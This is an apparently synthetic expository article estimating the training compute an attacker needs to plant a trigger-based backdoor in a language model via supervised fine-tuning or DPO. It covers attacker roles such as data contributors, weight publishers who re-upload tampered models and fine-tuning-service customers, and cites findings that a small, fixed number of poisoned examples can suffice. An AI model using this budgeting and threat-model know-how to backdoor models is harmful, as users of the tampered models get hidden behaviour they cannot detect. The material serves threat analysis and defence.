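# The compute cost of backdooring a language model by supervised fine-tuning or by preference optimisation

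## What a fine-tuning backdoor is, and who pays for the training

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase, a topic or a style of writing. The model responds normally to every other input, so routine testing can miss the backdoor. One way to plant a backdoor is through fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a comparatively small set of examples. The attacker arranges for some of those examples to train the model in the hidden behaviour, while the rest train it in the behaviour users want.

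Researchers differ on how much of an obstacle the computing cost is. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write that fine-tuning all of a large model takes substantial computational resources. *BackFlush* (2026), a paper on detecting and removing backdoors, calls the cost for large models "enormous" and gives it as a reason for attackers to edit a model's weights directly. But Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, write that even individual developers can now fine-tune general-purpose models fairly cheaply. These descriptions mean little without the size of the model, the amount of data and who is paying.

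### What training computes

A language model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has about 8 billion of them. Software first splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model then turns the tokens into lists of numbers, combines these with its parameters layer by layer, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. This calculation is called the forward pass.

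Training needs a measure of error, the loss, which compares those probabilities with the text the model should have produced. Zhao and colleagues give the usual form:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log P(x_t \mid x_{t-1}, \dots, x_1; \theta)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters and x_t for the token at position t. A correct token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11. The backward pass then works through the layers in reverse and calculates how a slight change to each parameter would raise or lower the loss. The optimiser, a part of the training program, uses these results to adjust the parameters to reduce the loss. Using a finished model requires only forward passes, while training also requires backward passes.

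The unit for this work is the FLOP, one floating-point addition or multiplication (floating point is the format in which computers usually hold fractions). FLOP measure an amount of work. Chip makers advertise FLOP per second, which is the speed at which a chip does that work.

### What the two methods train on

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains an already trained model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. Each training record pairs a prompt with the desired answer. A harmless record might pair a question about the boiling point of water at sea level with the answer "100 °C". The loss usually covers only the answer's tokens, but the model must also process the prompt, so both add to the compute. A training file can hold as few as 10 examples, the minimum set in OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, which recommends starting with 50.

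Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. In the sample record in OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, the prompt asks how cold San Francisco is today. The chosen answer gives a short forecast with the day's high and low temperatures, and the rejected one says only that the city is not particularly cold. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older way of learning from such pairs, first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer. DPO has no separate reward model and instead measures how far the trained model has moved from a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before DPO training.

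Each DPO record contains two answers, and both the model in training and the reference model compute probabilities for them, so it takes more computation than an SFT record with one answer of the same length. DPO may also follow SFT. OpenAI recommends supervised training on some of the preferred answers first, which means paying for two runs.

### How researchers measure a backdoor

A poisoned example is a training example made to teach the backdoor, and the rest are clean examples. Poisoned examples have the same format as clean ones, so both SFT and DPO datasets can contain them. The standard measure of a backdoor's effectiveness is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoored behaviour appears.

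A model that misbehaved on every input would have a 100% attack success rate, but its users would soon notice. Researchers therefore also report clean accuracy, which measures how well the model performs when the trigger is absent. Some also test inputs containing a near miss, a phrase that resembles the trigger without matching it.

The attack success rate also assumes that a behaviour either appears or does not, but some backdoors change behaviour by degree. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors that slant a model's answers about a chosen subject. They had another language model grade the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10, then divided the grade by 10. A score of 0.5 on that scale does not mean that the attack worked on half of the inputs, so it is not comparable to a success rate of 50%.

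Li and colleagues distinguish backdoors from "safety alignment drift", a general loosening or distortion of a model's safety behaviour after fine-tuning that needs no trigger. The two can occur together, but results on one do not carry over to the other. If fine-tuning on a small dataset makes a model more willing to answer harmful requests in general, that alone does not mean the model has a backdoor.

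### Who trains, and who pays

The literature is often vague about who supplies the data, who trains the model and who uses it, and *MetaBackdoor* (2026) criticises earlier work for blurring these roles. They matter for a budget because they determine who pays for the training compute.

| Attacker | Access needed | Who runs the training | What the attacker pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data contributor | A way to get examples into someone else's training set | The victim | Access, and writing the examples |
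| Weight publisher | A model to start from, hardware, and a site that will host the result | The attacker | All of the training |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | An account with the provider | The provider | A price per token |

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, assume an attacker who contributes data, can alter a fixed number of training examples in any way, and wants the model to keep its normal behaviour and abilities whenever the trigger is absent. They suggest that such an attacker might reach fine-tuning data by infiltrating outside contractors. They concede that researchers have studied the practicality of this less than that of tampering with the public web to reach a model's original training data. Li and colleagues add crowdsourcing and open-source communities, which are hard to vet and from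 which organisations often collect instruction data. Preference data have a similar weakness, since developers may deliberately gather human feedback from large numbers of people, as NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems.

The contributor controls only the data they supply. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), the attacker supplies a small fraction of the fine-tuning data but cannot change the model's architecture, the training program or its settings, and has no access to the inputs that people later submit. Someone still has to supply the trigger once the model is in use. In *MetaBackdoor*, the attacker may submit triggered inputs personally, for instance to a public chatbot, or may leave it to ordinary users to set off the backdoor unknowingly. Submitting them personally requires access to the finished model as well as to its data, though access to a public chatbot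 adds little to the cost.

The contributor pays nothing for training. The victim pays for all of it, including the compute that goes into learning the backdoor, and chooses whether to run SFT or DPO. The extra compute that DPO needs therefore hardly matters to this attacker, although a preference pair requires writing two answers where an SFT record requires one. Growth in the victim's clean data doesn't directly cost the contributor anything either. It would matter if the attacker had to poison a fixed share of the data, but Souly and colleagues found that success depends mainly on the absolute number of poisoned examples.

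Experiments on this kind of attack can give a misleading impression of the attacker's costs, because the researchers also have to do the victim's training. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and repeated some of the work on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning interface. In the attack they have in mind, the victim would pay for both.

In Das and colleagues' account, the adversary is instead the model builder, who has full access to the parameters and the training process, and the victims are the people who adopt the model. The builder fine-tunes an existing model, which costs far less than training one from scratch, and distributes the result through a site such as Hugging Face, where anyone can share models. *BackFlush* describes the same method, in which an attacker downloads a clean model, inserts the backdoor and uploads it again. An attacker who publishes weights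 may also release only an adapter, a small set of added matrices that users attach to a model they already have, and this changes how much compute the attack needs.

A publisher who controls the training can poison any share of the data, up to all of it. Das and colleagues point out that earlier work mostly kept poisoned examples to about 5% of the training set or less, because an attacker who only contributes data has to escape the model builder's notice. Each clean example the publisher includes to preserve the model's general abilities adds to their computing bill. In the experiments by Das and colleagues, DPO also took more compute than SFT, because it made three passes through the data instead of two and each pass required more arithmetic.

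The publisher must also get people to use the model, and a FLOP count does not include that effort. Das and colleagues assume that victims choose a model for its usefulness and may check it on a standard test of general knowledge. Victims have little else to go on. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes that people who download a model can only submit inputs and observe outputs, and cannot see the training data or the weights. This is realistic about the training data, which the publisher can withhold, but too strict about the weights, which anyone who downloads the model has.

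A fine-tuning service offers a third arrangement. In the version that *Surgery* (2026) describes, the customer uploads a dataset, and the provider trains a model on it and hosts the result, which the customer uses over the internet. NIST places public fine-tuning interfaces under "model control", alongside openly available weights, because the interfaces let customers modify a model's parameters. The customer is therefore closer to a publisher than to a contributor, except that the provider holds the finished model. *Surgery* deals with harmful data that undermine a model's safety training, which can happen without a trigger. A customer who plants a backdoor gains little from it until other people use the model, for example in a product that the customer sells.

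The customer rents no hardware and pays by the token. According to Together AI's *Pricing*, that company's rate depends on the size of the model, on whether the job is SFT or DPO, and on whether training updates the whole model or only an adapter. Together AI's *Fine-Tuning Pricing* gives the rule for counting:

tokens billed = (epochs × tokens in the training set) + (evaluations × tokens in the validation set)

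An epoch is one pass through the training set, and the validation set is the examples held back to check progress. The customer therefore sees different prices for SFT and DPO, and the difference in price need not match the difference in computation. OpenAI charges on a simpler basis. Its *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* mentions that the company bills both supervised and preference fine-tuning by the number of tokens in the training data.

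OpenAI is closing this route. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, and the remaining active customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. OpenAI also scheduled its fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo models, the type that Souly and colleagues used, for shutdown on 23 October 2026, so anyone repeating their experiment would need a different model.

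A weight publisher's computing bill is the FLOP per example multiplied by the number of examples (counting repeats) and the price per FLOP. A service customer pays the provider's rate, which replaces the FLOP per example and the price per FLOP in that calculation. A data contributor only has to consider the number of poisoned examples. The standard job used here is one pass over 1,000 examples of 512 tokens each, or 512,000 tokens, with a dense model of 8 billion parameters, meaning one that uses every parameter to process every token. The remaining questions are how many FLOP each example takes, how many of the 1,000 examples would have to be poisoned, and what a FLOP costs.

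## The cost of supervised fine-tuning: parameters, sequence length, examples and epochs

Supervised fine-tuning takes about six FLOP per parameter per training token, or roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for the standard job. Including a backdoor in the data doesn't change the count, because a poisoned example goes through the same calculation as a clean one of equal length.

The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which used it as a simple measure of compute to study how language models improve with size. Researchers still use it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it to budget experiments on chess-playing models, and *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare ways of teaching models mathematics.

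### Six FLOP per parameter per token

Most of a language model's parameters sit in weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Consider one with P rows and M columns, and so P × M parameters. A token arrives at the matrix as a list of P numbers, x, and leaves as a list of M numbers, y:

$$y_j = \sum_i x_i W_{ij}$$

Each weight W_ij takes part in one multiplication (by x_i) and one addition (into the sum for y_j), so the forward pass uses 2 FLOP per parameter for each token.

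The backward pass begins with the gradient g_j, the rate at which the loss would rise if y_j rose slightly. From it the software works out two things:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}} = x_i\, g_j \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j W_{ij}\, g_j$$

The left-hand formula gives the weight's gradient, which the optimiser uses. It takes one multiplication per weight, plus one addition because training sums the gradient over all the tokens in a batch. The right-hand formula gives the gradient for the inputs, which the previous layer uses in its own backward calculation. This also takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. The backward pass therefore takes 4 FLOP per parameter, twice as much as the forward pass, for a total of 6. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, an online guide to training large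 models, gives the same derivation for whole batches of tokens.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million parameters. Processing one token through it takes 34 million FLOP in the forward pass and 67 million in the backward pass, about 101 million in all. Adding up every matrix in a model with N parameters gives 6N FLOP per token, which is 48 billion for a model with 8 billion parameters. These figures apply when training updates every weight. Low-rank adapters leave the original weights frozen, so training doesn't calculate gradients for them.

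### From one token to a training run

A run over n examples of L tokens each, repeated for E epochs, processes n × L × E tokens. Its cost is

$$C = 6 \cdot N \cdot n \cdot L \cdot E$$

Shen and colleagues use this formula for their own supervised fine-tuning. For the standard job, it gives 6 × 8 billion × 1,000 × 512 × 1, which is 2.46 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or about 2.5 × 10¹³ FLOP per example.

Real fine-tuning runs are often far larger. Limozin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three epochs on about 46,000 worked mathematics solutions, averaging 4,200 tokens each. They put the compute at 2.43 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, nearly a thousand times that of the standard job.

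The number of examples alone can be a poor guide to how much compute fine-tuning takes. In experiments for *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) included a dataset of 1,000 examples, the same number as in the standard job. But these examples averaged about 10,000 tokens, prompt included, and the training ran for five epochs. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the formula gives about 2.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 86 times the compute of the standard job.

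We can also check the rule against Ding and colleagues' results, because they counted their compute with a more detailed, layer-by-layer method. They report 335.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for one of their longest runs, which made 6,120 updates, each on 512 examples averaging about 2,300 tokens. Their main model, Qwen2.5-7B, has about 7.6 billion parameters despite its name. With that parameter count, the simple rule gives about 331 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is close enough for a budget.

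### What sequence length adds

The 6N rule covers multiplication by the model's parameters, including those in attention, the calculation in which each token draws on information from the tokens before it. The rule omits the arithmetic that attention uses to compare tokens with one another, because that arithmetic involves no parameters.

The amount depends on the number of layers and on the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. For every pair of tokens, each layer calculates a score for how relevant one is to the other, at a cost of about 2 × width FLOP. Using the score to weight the earlier token's information costs about the same again. A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, a restriction called causal masking, so in a sequence of L tokens it has about L/2 partners on average. The forward pass therefore takes about 2 × layers × L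 × width FLOP per token, the figure that Kaplan and colleagues give. Training triples it, as it does the parameter cost. The fuller formula for a run is

$$C = E \cdot n \cdot \left(6 N L + 6 \cdot \text{layers} \cdot \text{width} \cdot L^2\right)$$

Doubling the number of examples or epochs doubles the total compute. Doubling the length of the examples doubles the first term but quadruples the second, since there are twice as many tokens and each attends to twice as many others. Compute grows in proportion to the number of parameters as long as the first term dominates.

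Attention adds little compute when training examples are short. An 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 uses 48 billion FLOP per token for calculations with its parameters. When sequences are 512 tokens long, comparing tokens requires about 0.4 billion more, an increase of about 0.8%. The two amounts become equal at a sequence length of around 61,000 tokens.

*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022), Ding and colleagues, and *How To Scale Your Model* count every pair of tokens, including the half that causal masking rules out. This doubles the attention term to about 1.7% at 512 tokens and lowers the crossover to about 30,500 tokens. Which count is right depends on whether the training software skips the masked pairs, but the choice makes no practical difference for the standard job.

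In Kaplan and colleagues' formulas, the attention term equals the parameter term when a model's width is one-twelfth of the sequence length. The attention term is therefore small only when the sequence is much shorter than twelve times the width. Kaplan and colleagues suggest a looser condition, that the term is relatively small whenever the width is more than one-twelfth of the sequence length.

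The table changes one factor of the standard job at a time. Costs are in units of 10¹⁶ FLOP.

| Job | Parameter term | Attention term | Total | Multiple of the standard job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard job | 2.46 | 0.02 | 2.48 | 1 |
| 3 epochs | 7.37 | 0.06 | 7.43 | 3 |
| 10,000 examples | 24.6 | 0.21 | 24.8 | 10 |
| 70 billion parameters (80 layers, width 8,192) | 21.5 | 0.10 | 21.6 | 8.7 |
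| 4,096 tokens per example | 19.7 | 1.3 | 21.0 | 8.5 |
| 65,536 tokens per example | 315 | 338 | 652 | 263 |

Examples of 4,096 tokens are eight times as long as those in the standard job and take 8.5 times as much compute, so the quadratic term still hardly matters. At 65,536 tokens, examples are 128 times as long and take 263 times as much compute.

Average length can understate the compute used by attention if a dataset mixes short and very long examples. *NSP* (2026), a paper on training with sequences of varying length, reports a batch in which the short sequences contained 62% of the tokens but accounted for only 13% of the FLOP. The same could happen on a smaller scale in fine-tuning. If 990 of the 1,000 examples in the standard job had 100 tokens each and the other ten had 41,300, the average would still be 512 and the parameter term would not change, but attention would add about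 55% to it instead of 0.8%.

### Padding and prompts

GPUs process batches most easily when every sequence has the same length. One way to arrange this is to cut long examples short and fill out short ones with meaningless tokens, known as padding. Shen and colleagues did this, so their formula can use a single length for all examples. The model processes padding like any other text but learns nothing from it. If the 1,000 examples in the standard job contained only 200 real tokens each and the software padded them to 512, the run would still take 2.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with 0.96 × 10¹⁶ without padding.

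The alternative is packing, which places several examples end to end in one sequence. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version for pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, that blocks attention between documents in the same sequence so they cannot influence one another. Packing removes most of the padding, so the parameter term depends almost entirely on the total number of real tokens. If the software also skips the blocked comparisons, L in the attention term is the length of an individual example, not of the much longer packed sequence.

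Shen and colleagues and Limozin and colleagues both exclude prompt tokens from the loss, but each prompt token still takes close to the full 6N FLOPs. Unlike padding, the prompt affects the answer through attention, so the backward pass must also compute gradients through the model's representation of the prompt.

Some published compute figures leave out prompts. Limozin and colleagues count only response tokens, which probably matters little for long mathematical solutions. In the largest dataset that Ding and colleagues used, prompts averaged 78 tokens and responses 3,693, so ignoring the prompts would understate the compute by about 2%. The error is much larger when answers are short. With a 400-token prompt and a 112-token answer, counting only the answer tokens would give less than a quarter of the true compute.

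### Recomputing to save memory

To calculate a weight's gradient, the backward pass needs the inputs that the weight received during the forward pass. Software normally stores these intermediate results, called activations, until the backward pass uses them. How To Scale Your Model estimates that a large model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192 would need about 84 terabytes of memory to store them all for a batch of 4 million tokens.

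Fine-tuning on short examples needs far less memory for activations. The same method gives an estimate of about 2.7 gigabytes for one 512-token example in an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers. Activation memory grows in proportion to the batch size, and the activations have to share the GPU's memory with the weights, gradients and optimiser data.

If memory is short, the software can save it by storing only some of the activations and recalculating the rest when needed, a technique called activation checkpointing or activation recomputation. In its full form, described in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), the model runs the forward pass a second time just before the backward pass. This adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token and brings the total to about 8N FLOP per token, a third more than without checkpointing. The standard job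 would then take 3.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

Measurements roughly agree. Korthikanti and colleagues found that full recomputation raised the time for a forward and backward pass through one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model by 39%, from 19.6 to 27.2 milliseconds. They saw overheads of 30–40% in complete training runs. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured 8.32 FLOP per parameter per token in pretraining and attributes most of the excess over 6 to checkpointing.

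Recomputing only some of the activations reduces the extra compute. Korthikanti and colleagues found that certain activations inside attention take up a lot of memory but little compute to recalculate. Recomputing only those would add 2.7% to the FLOP for GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, and save 70% of the activation memory. On one layer of the 22-billion-parameter model, this selective method added 7% to the time. It suits long sequences best, because the memory taken by the activations it discards grows with the square of the sequence length.

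Whether a fine-tuning run takes 6N or 8N FLOPs per token depends on the hardware and settings as well as the model. Reflection AI needed no recomputation in pretraining but used full recomputation for reinforcement learning on long texts. An attacker with a small GPU may need full recomputation, which adds a third to the compute, while one who rents a larger GPU or trains on fewer examples at a time may avoid it.

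Korthikanti and colleagues call the two counts "model FLOPs" and "hardware FLOPs". Model FLOPs are the operations in one forward and one backward pass, however the software carries them out, and hardware FLOPs are those the chip actually performs, including any recomputation. The 6N rule estimates model FLOPs. A training speed stated in model FLOP per second already reflects the time spent on recomputation, so dividing an 8N count by that speed to estimate training time would count the recomputation twice.

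### Which parameters to count

There is some disagreement about what N should include. A model first looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds one list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. Looking up a list takes almost no arithmetic, so these parameters increase the model's size but add little compute. In its last step, the model multiplies its final result by a table of similar size to produce a probability for every possible next token. This is an ordinary matrix multiplication, which takes the full 6 FLOP per parameter.

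Kaplan and colleagues left both vocabulary tables out of N. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Chinchilla, the other well-known study of how models scale, counted all parameters. Reflection AI includes the output table and excludes the input table. Of the three counts, this is the closest match to the computation the chip performs.

The choice of which vocabulary tables to count makes little difference for Llama-3.1-8B. Its vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and its width is 4,096, so each table contains about 0.5 billion parameters. The standard job takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP counting both tables, 2.3 × 10¹⁶ counting only the output table and 2.1 × 10¹⁶ counting neither. The choice matters more for small models, because the vocabulary accounts for a larger share of their parameters. A model with 12 layers, a width of 768 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens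 has about 85 million parameters in its layers and another 38 million in a single vocabulary table.

The correction is much larger for mixture-of-experts models. Many of their layers contain a set of alternative blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. N should therefore be the number of active parameters, those used for a given token. Reflection AI's open-weight model Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. Running the standard job on Beam would take about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, around three times as much as on the 8-billion-parameter model. Using the total parameter count would give 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is 21 times too high.

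This means that fine-tuning a very large model can take surprisingly little arithmetic, but it still takes a lot of memory. Different tokens use different experts, so all 501.3 billion parameters have to be available. At two bytes each, they fill about a terabyte, before counting the gradients. A weight publisher working with such a model would therefore need many GPUs even for a job with a modest FLOP count.

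### Where the rule fails

The rule leaves out some kinds of work because they are normally too small to matter. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that carry out research on language models, uses a more exact count based on the operations a model executes, but still omits the optimiser's updates and minor steps such as normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between layers. A common optimiser performs perhaps ten to twenty operations per parameter at each update, while the forward and backward passes perform more than 24,000 per parameter for a batch of eight standard examples. The optimiser's share would become noticeable only if each update used just a few dozen tokens.

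Leaving attention out of the FLOP count causes a more serious error when sequences are long. Reflection AI leaves it out, which is reasonable for its pretraining, where attention accounted for about 2% of the total. But by the same count, training used 21% of the GPUs' peak speed in pretraining and only 7.7% in later training on contexts of 512,000 tokens. Some of that drop may be due to the omitted attention work rather than idle hardware.

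The formula also gives the total compute only if the first run works. Limozin and colleagues found that results can depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Their model averaged 48.3 on a group of benchmarks with one published set of settings and 53.8 with another. Someone who doesn't know in advance which settings will work may need several runs, each using the full amount of compute.

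A FLOP count also doesn't measure how much a model learns. Limozin and colleagues found a bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. In some configurations, the software processed several small groups of examples before each update but passed only the first group's gradients to the optimiser, so most of the GPUs' arithmetic had no effect on the model. Fixing the bug raised the average score from 48.3 to 53.4 without changing the theoretical FLOP count. The same amount of compute could likewise give an attacker a working backdoor or a failed one.

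The 6N figure covers one forward and one backward pass through one model, but some training methods require more. In the form of reinforcement learning that Shen and colleagues used, the model first generates its own answers, which takes 2N FLOP per token. A frozen reference model then processes those answers, which takes another 2N, and the training step takes the usual 6N, for a total of 10N. Supervised fine-tuning has neither extra step, but DPO also uses a reference model.

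## The cost of direct preference optimisation, and why it is two to three times higher

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes about 6.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for the standard job, 8/3 times as much as supervised fine-tuning. The additional compute goes to training on a second answer in each record and to running the reference model's forward passes on both answers. Some ways of running DPO reduce the ratio to 2 or lower, while extra computation before training can raise it above 3.

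### The DPO loss

The method comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. In compact form, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\right]$$

with

$$\Delta_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) \qquad\qquad \Delta_l = \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

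Here x is the prompt, y_w the chosen answer and y_l the rejected one. The probability that the model in training gives to the whole chosen answer is π_θ(y_w | x), the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The reference model's probability for the same answer is π_ref(y_w | x), and 𝔼 is an average over the preference pairs.

Δ_w measures how far training has moved the log-probability of the chosen answer from its starting value, and Δ_l measures the same for the rejected answer. β controls how close the trained model has to stay to the reference model. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

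At the start of training the two models are identical, so Δ_w and Δ_l are both zero, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 5. The expression inside σ becomes 0.1 × 10 = 1, so σ rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, so it can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less likely. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) saw this in *Rethinking DPO* when they trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 epochs on 1% of a preference dataset. Both answers became less likely, and the rejected answer's probability fell faster. One remedy is to add the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen answer.

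The gradient of the loss shows what the hardware has to calculate:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\,w \left(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right)\right]$$

The weight w is 1 minus the value of σ in the loss. It is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the ranking improves, from 0.5 to 0.27 in the example above. Calculating w requires the probability of each answer under each model, which takes four forward passes. The two gradients in the brackets are for the model being trained, so that model also needs a backward pass for each answer. The reference model is frozen, so it needs no backward passes.

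### One step on one pair

Consider a pair in which the prompt and either answer together come to L tokens. With 2 FLOP per parameter per token for a forward pass and 4 for a backward pass, the step costs:

| Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Trained model, forward pass on both answers | 4·N·L |
| Reference model, forward pass on both answers | 4·N·L |
| Trained model, backward pass on both answers | 8·N·L |
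| Total for the pair | 16·N·L |

DPO processes twice as many tokens per example as SFT and spends 8N FLOP on each instead of 6N, for a total of 16·N·L. An SFT example of the same length takes 6·N·L, so DPO needs 8/3 times as much compute. Combining the four probabilities into a loss adds very few operations.

The standard DPO job uses 1,000 preference pairs, with 512 tokens in each prompt-and-answer sequence. It takes 16 × 8 billion × 512 × 1,000 = 6.55 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with 2.46 × 10¹⁶ for SFT. Comparing tokens in attention adds 0.8% to both figures. Full activation recomputation raises the counts to 20·N·L for DPO and 8·N·L for SFT. This lowers the ratio of DPO to SFT compute slightly, to 2.5, because recomputation repeats the trained model's forward pass but not the reference model's.

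Published comparisons don't always include the reference model. *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model* (Deng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) puts the overhead of DPO at 2.0 times that of SFT. That figure includes the doubled data but not the reference model's forward passes, which make up a quarter of the arithmetic in plain DPO.

### What lowers the ratio

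The reference model never changes, so it gives an answer the same probability in every epoch. Software can run it over the dataset once, before training, and store one number per answer. Over E epochs, the ratio to SFT becomes

$$\frac{12 \cdot N \cdot L \cdot E + 4 \cdot N \cdot L}{6 \cdot N \cdot L \cdot E} = 2 + \frac{2}{3E}$$

Storing the reference model's scores saves no arithmetic in a single epoch, so the standard job still takes 6.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The ratio of DPO compute to supervised fine-tuning compute falls to 2.33 with two epochs and 2.22 with three. Storing the scores saves memory even in a single epoch, because the reference model can be removed from the GPU before training starts. This frees 16 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter.

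The number of epochs can matter more than this saving. Das and colleagues trained for three epochs with DPO and two with SFT. For full fine-tuning on equal numbers of equally long examples, three epochs of DPO would take four times as much compute as two of SFT, or 3.3 times as much with stored reference scores.

Some other methods, including SimPO and ORPO, learn from preference pairs without a reference model. SimPO scores each answer by its average log-probability per token under the model being trained, and pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's by a set margin. ORPO compares the odds of the two answers. Both methods need forward and backward passes through only the trained model, which take 12·N·L FLOP per pair. The ratio is therefore 2 for any number of epochs, and the standard job takes 4.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

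Going from 16·N·L to 12·N·L should reduce compute by 25%. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) measured savings of roughly 20% in running time and about 10% in memory per GPU, compared with an ordinary implementation of DPO on eight H100 GPUs. The time saving is close to the prediction, given that training also spends time on things other than passes through a model.

However, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that SimPO, which omits the reference model, gives the trained model more freedom to drift or collapse and can be less stable than DPO when training is aggressive. One failed SimPO run would waste 12·N·L per pair, three times what omitting the reference model saves.

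The prompt offers another saving. Ordinary implementations build two separate sequences, one with the prompt and the chosen answer and the other with the prompt and the rejected answer, so the models process the prompt twice. Software can instead process it once and attach both answers to it, as long as it stops each answer from attending to the other. With P tokens in the prompt and A in each answer, a pair then takes 8·N·(P + 2A) FLOP, and the ratio to SFT is

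$$\frac{4}{3} \cdot \frac{P + 2A}{P + A}$$

The ratio is still close to 8/3 when the prompt is very short. It falls to 2 when the prompt is as long as each answer, and approaches 4/3 as the prompt grows much longer than the answers. A 400-token prompt with two 112-token answers gives a ratio of 1.63 and a total of 4.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for 1,000 pairs.

The table applies each variant to the standard job, and to the same job with three epochs. Costs are in units of 10¹⁶ FLOP.

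| Method | One epoch | Ratio to SFT | Three epochs | Ratio to SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.5 | 1 | 7.4 | 1 |
| Plain DPO | 6.6 | 2.67 | 19.7 | 2.67 |
| DPO with stored reference scores | 6.6 | 2.67 | 16.4 | 2.22 |
| SimPO or ORPO | 4.9 | 2 | 14.7 | 2 |
| DPO, 256-token prompt processed once | 4.9 | 2 | 14.7 | 2 |
| DPO, 400-token prompt processed once | 4.0 | 1.63 | 12.0 | 1.63 |

The answers may also differ in length. Plain DPO takes 8N FLOP for each token in either sequence, so the ratio is 2 if the sequence with the rejected answer is half as long as the one with the chosen answer. Padding the shorter sequence to the length of the longer one brings the ratio back to 8/3.

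### Work outside the training step

The count so far excludes the compute needed to generate the two answers to each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues describe a procedure that begins by sampling both answers from the reference model and asking people which they prefer. They add that developers would rather reuse public preference datasets, which requires no compute for generating answers.

Generating an answer takes about 2N FLOP per token, including prompt tokens, if the software keeps its intermediate results for earlier tokens. Generating the 1,000 rejected answers for the standard job with the same 8-billion-parameter model would add about 0.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and raise the ratio to 3. Generating both answers in each pair would raise it to 3.3. With more epochs, generation would be a smaller share of the total compute, because each answer has to be generated only once.

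Online versions of DPO keep generating new answers as the model changes. Deng and colleagues estimate that their online version takes 688 times as much compute as SFT. But their formula counts a full pass over the preceding text for every new token, so one answer takes as much compute as 256 ordinary forward passes. Generation software normally stores the results for earlier tokens, which reduces the compute for an answer to about that of one forward pass. With that change, their figures give about 8 times as much compute as SFT.

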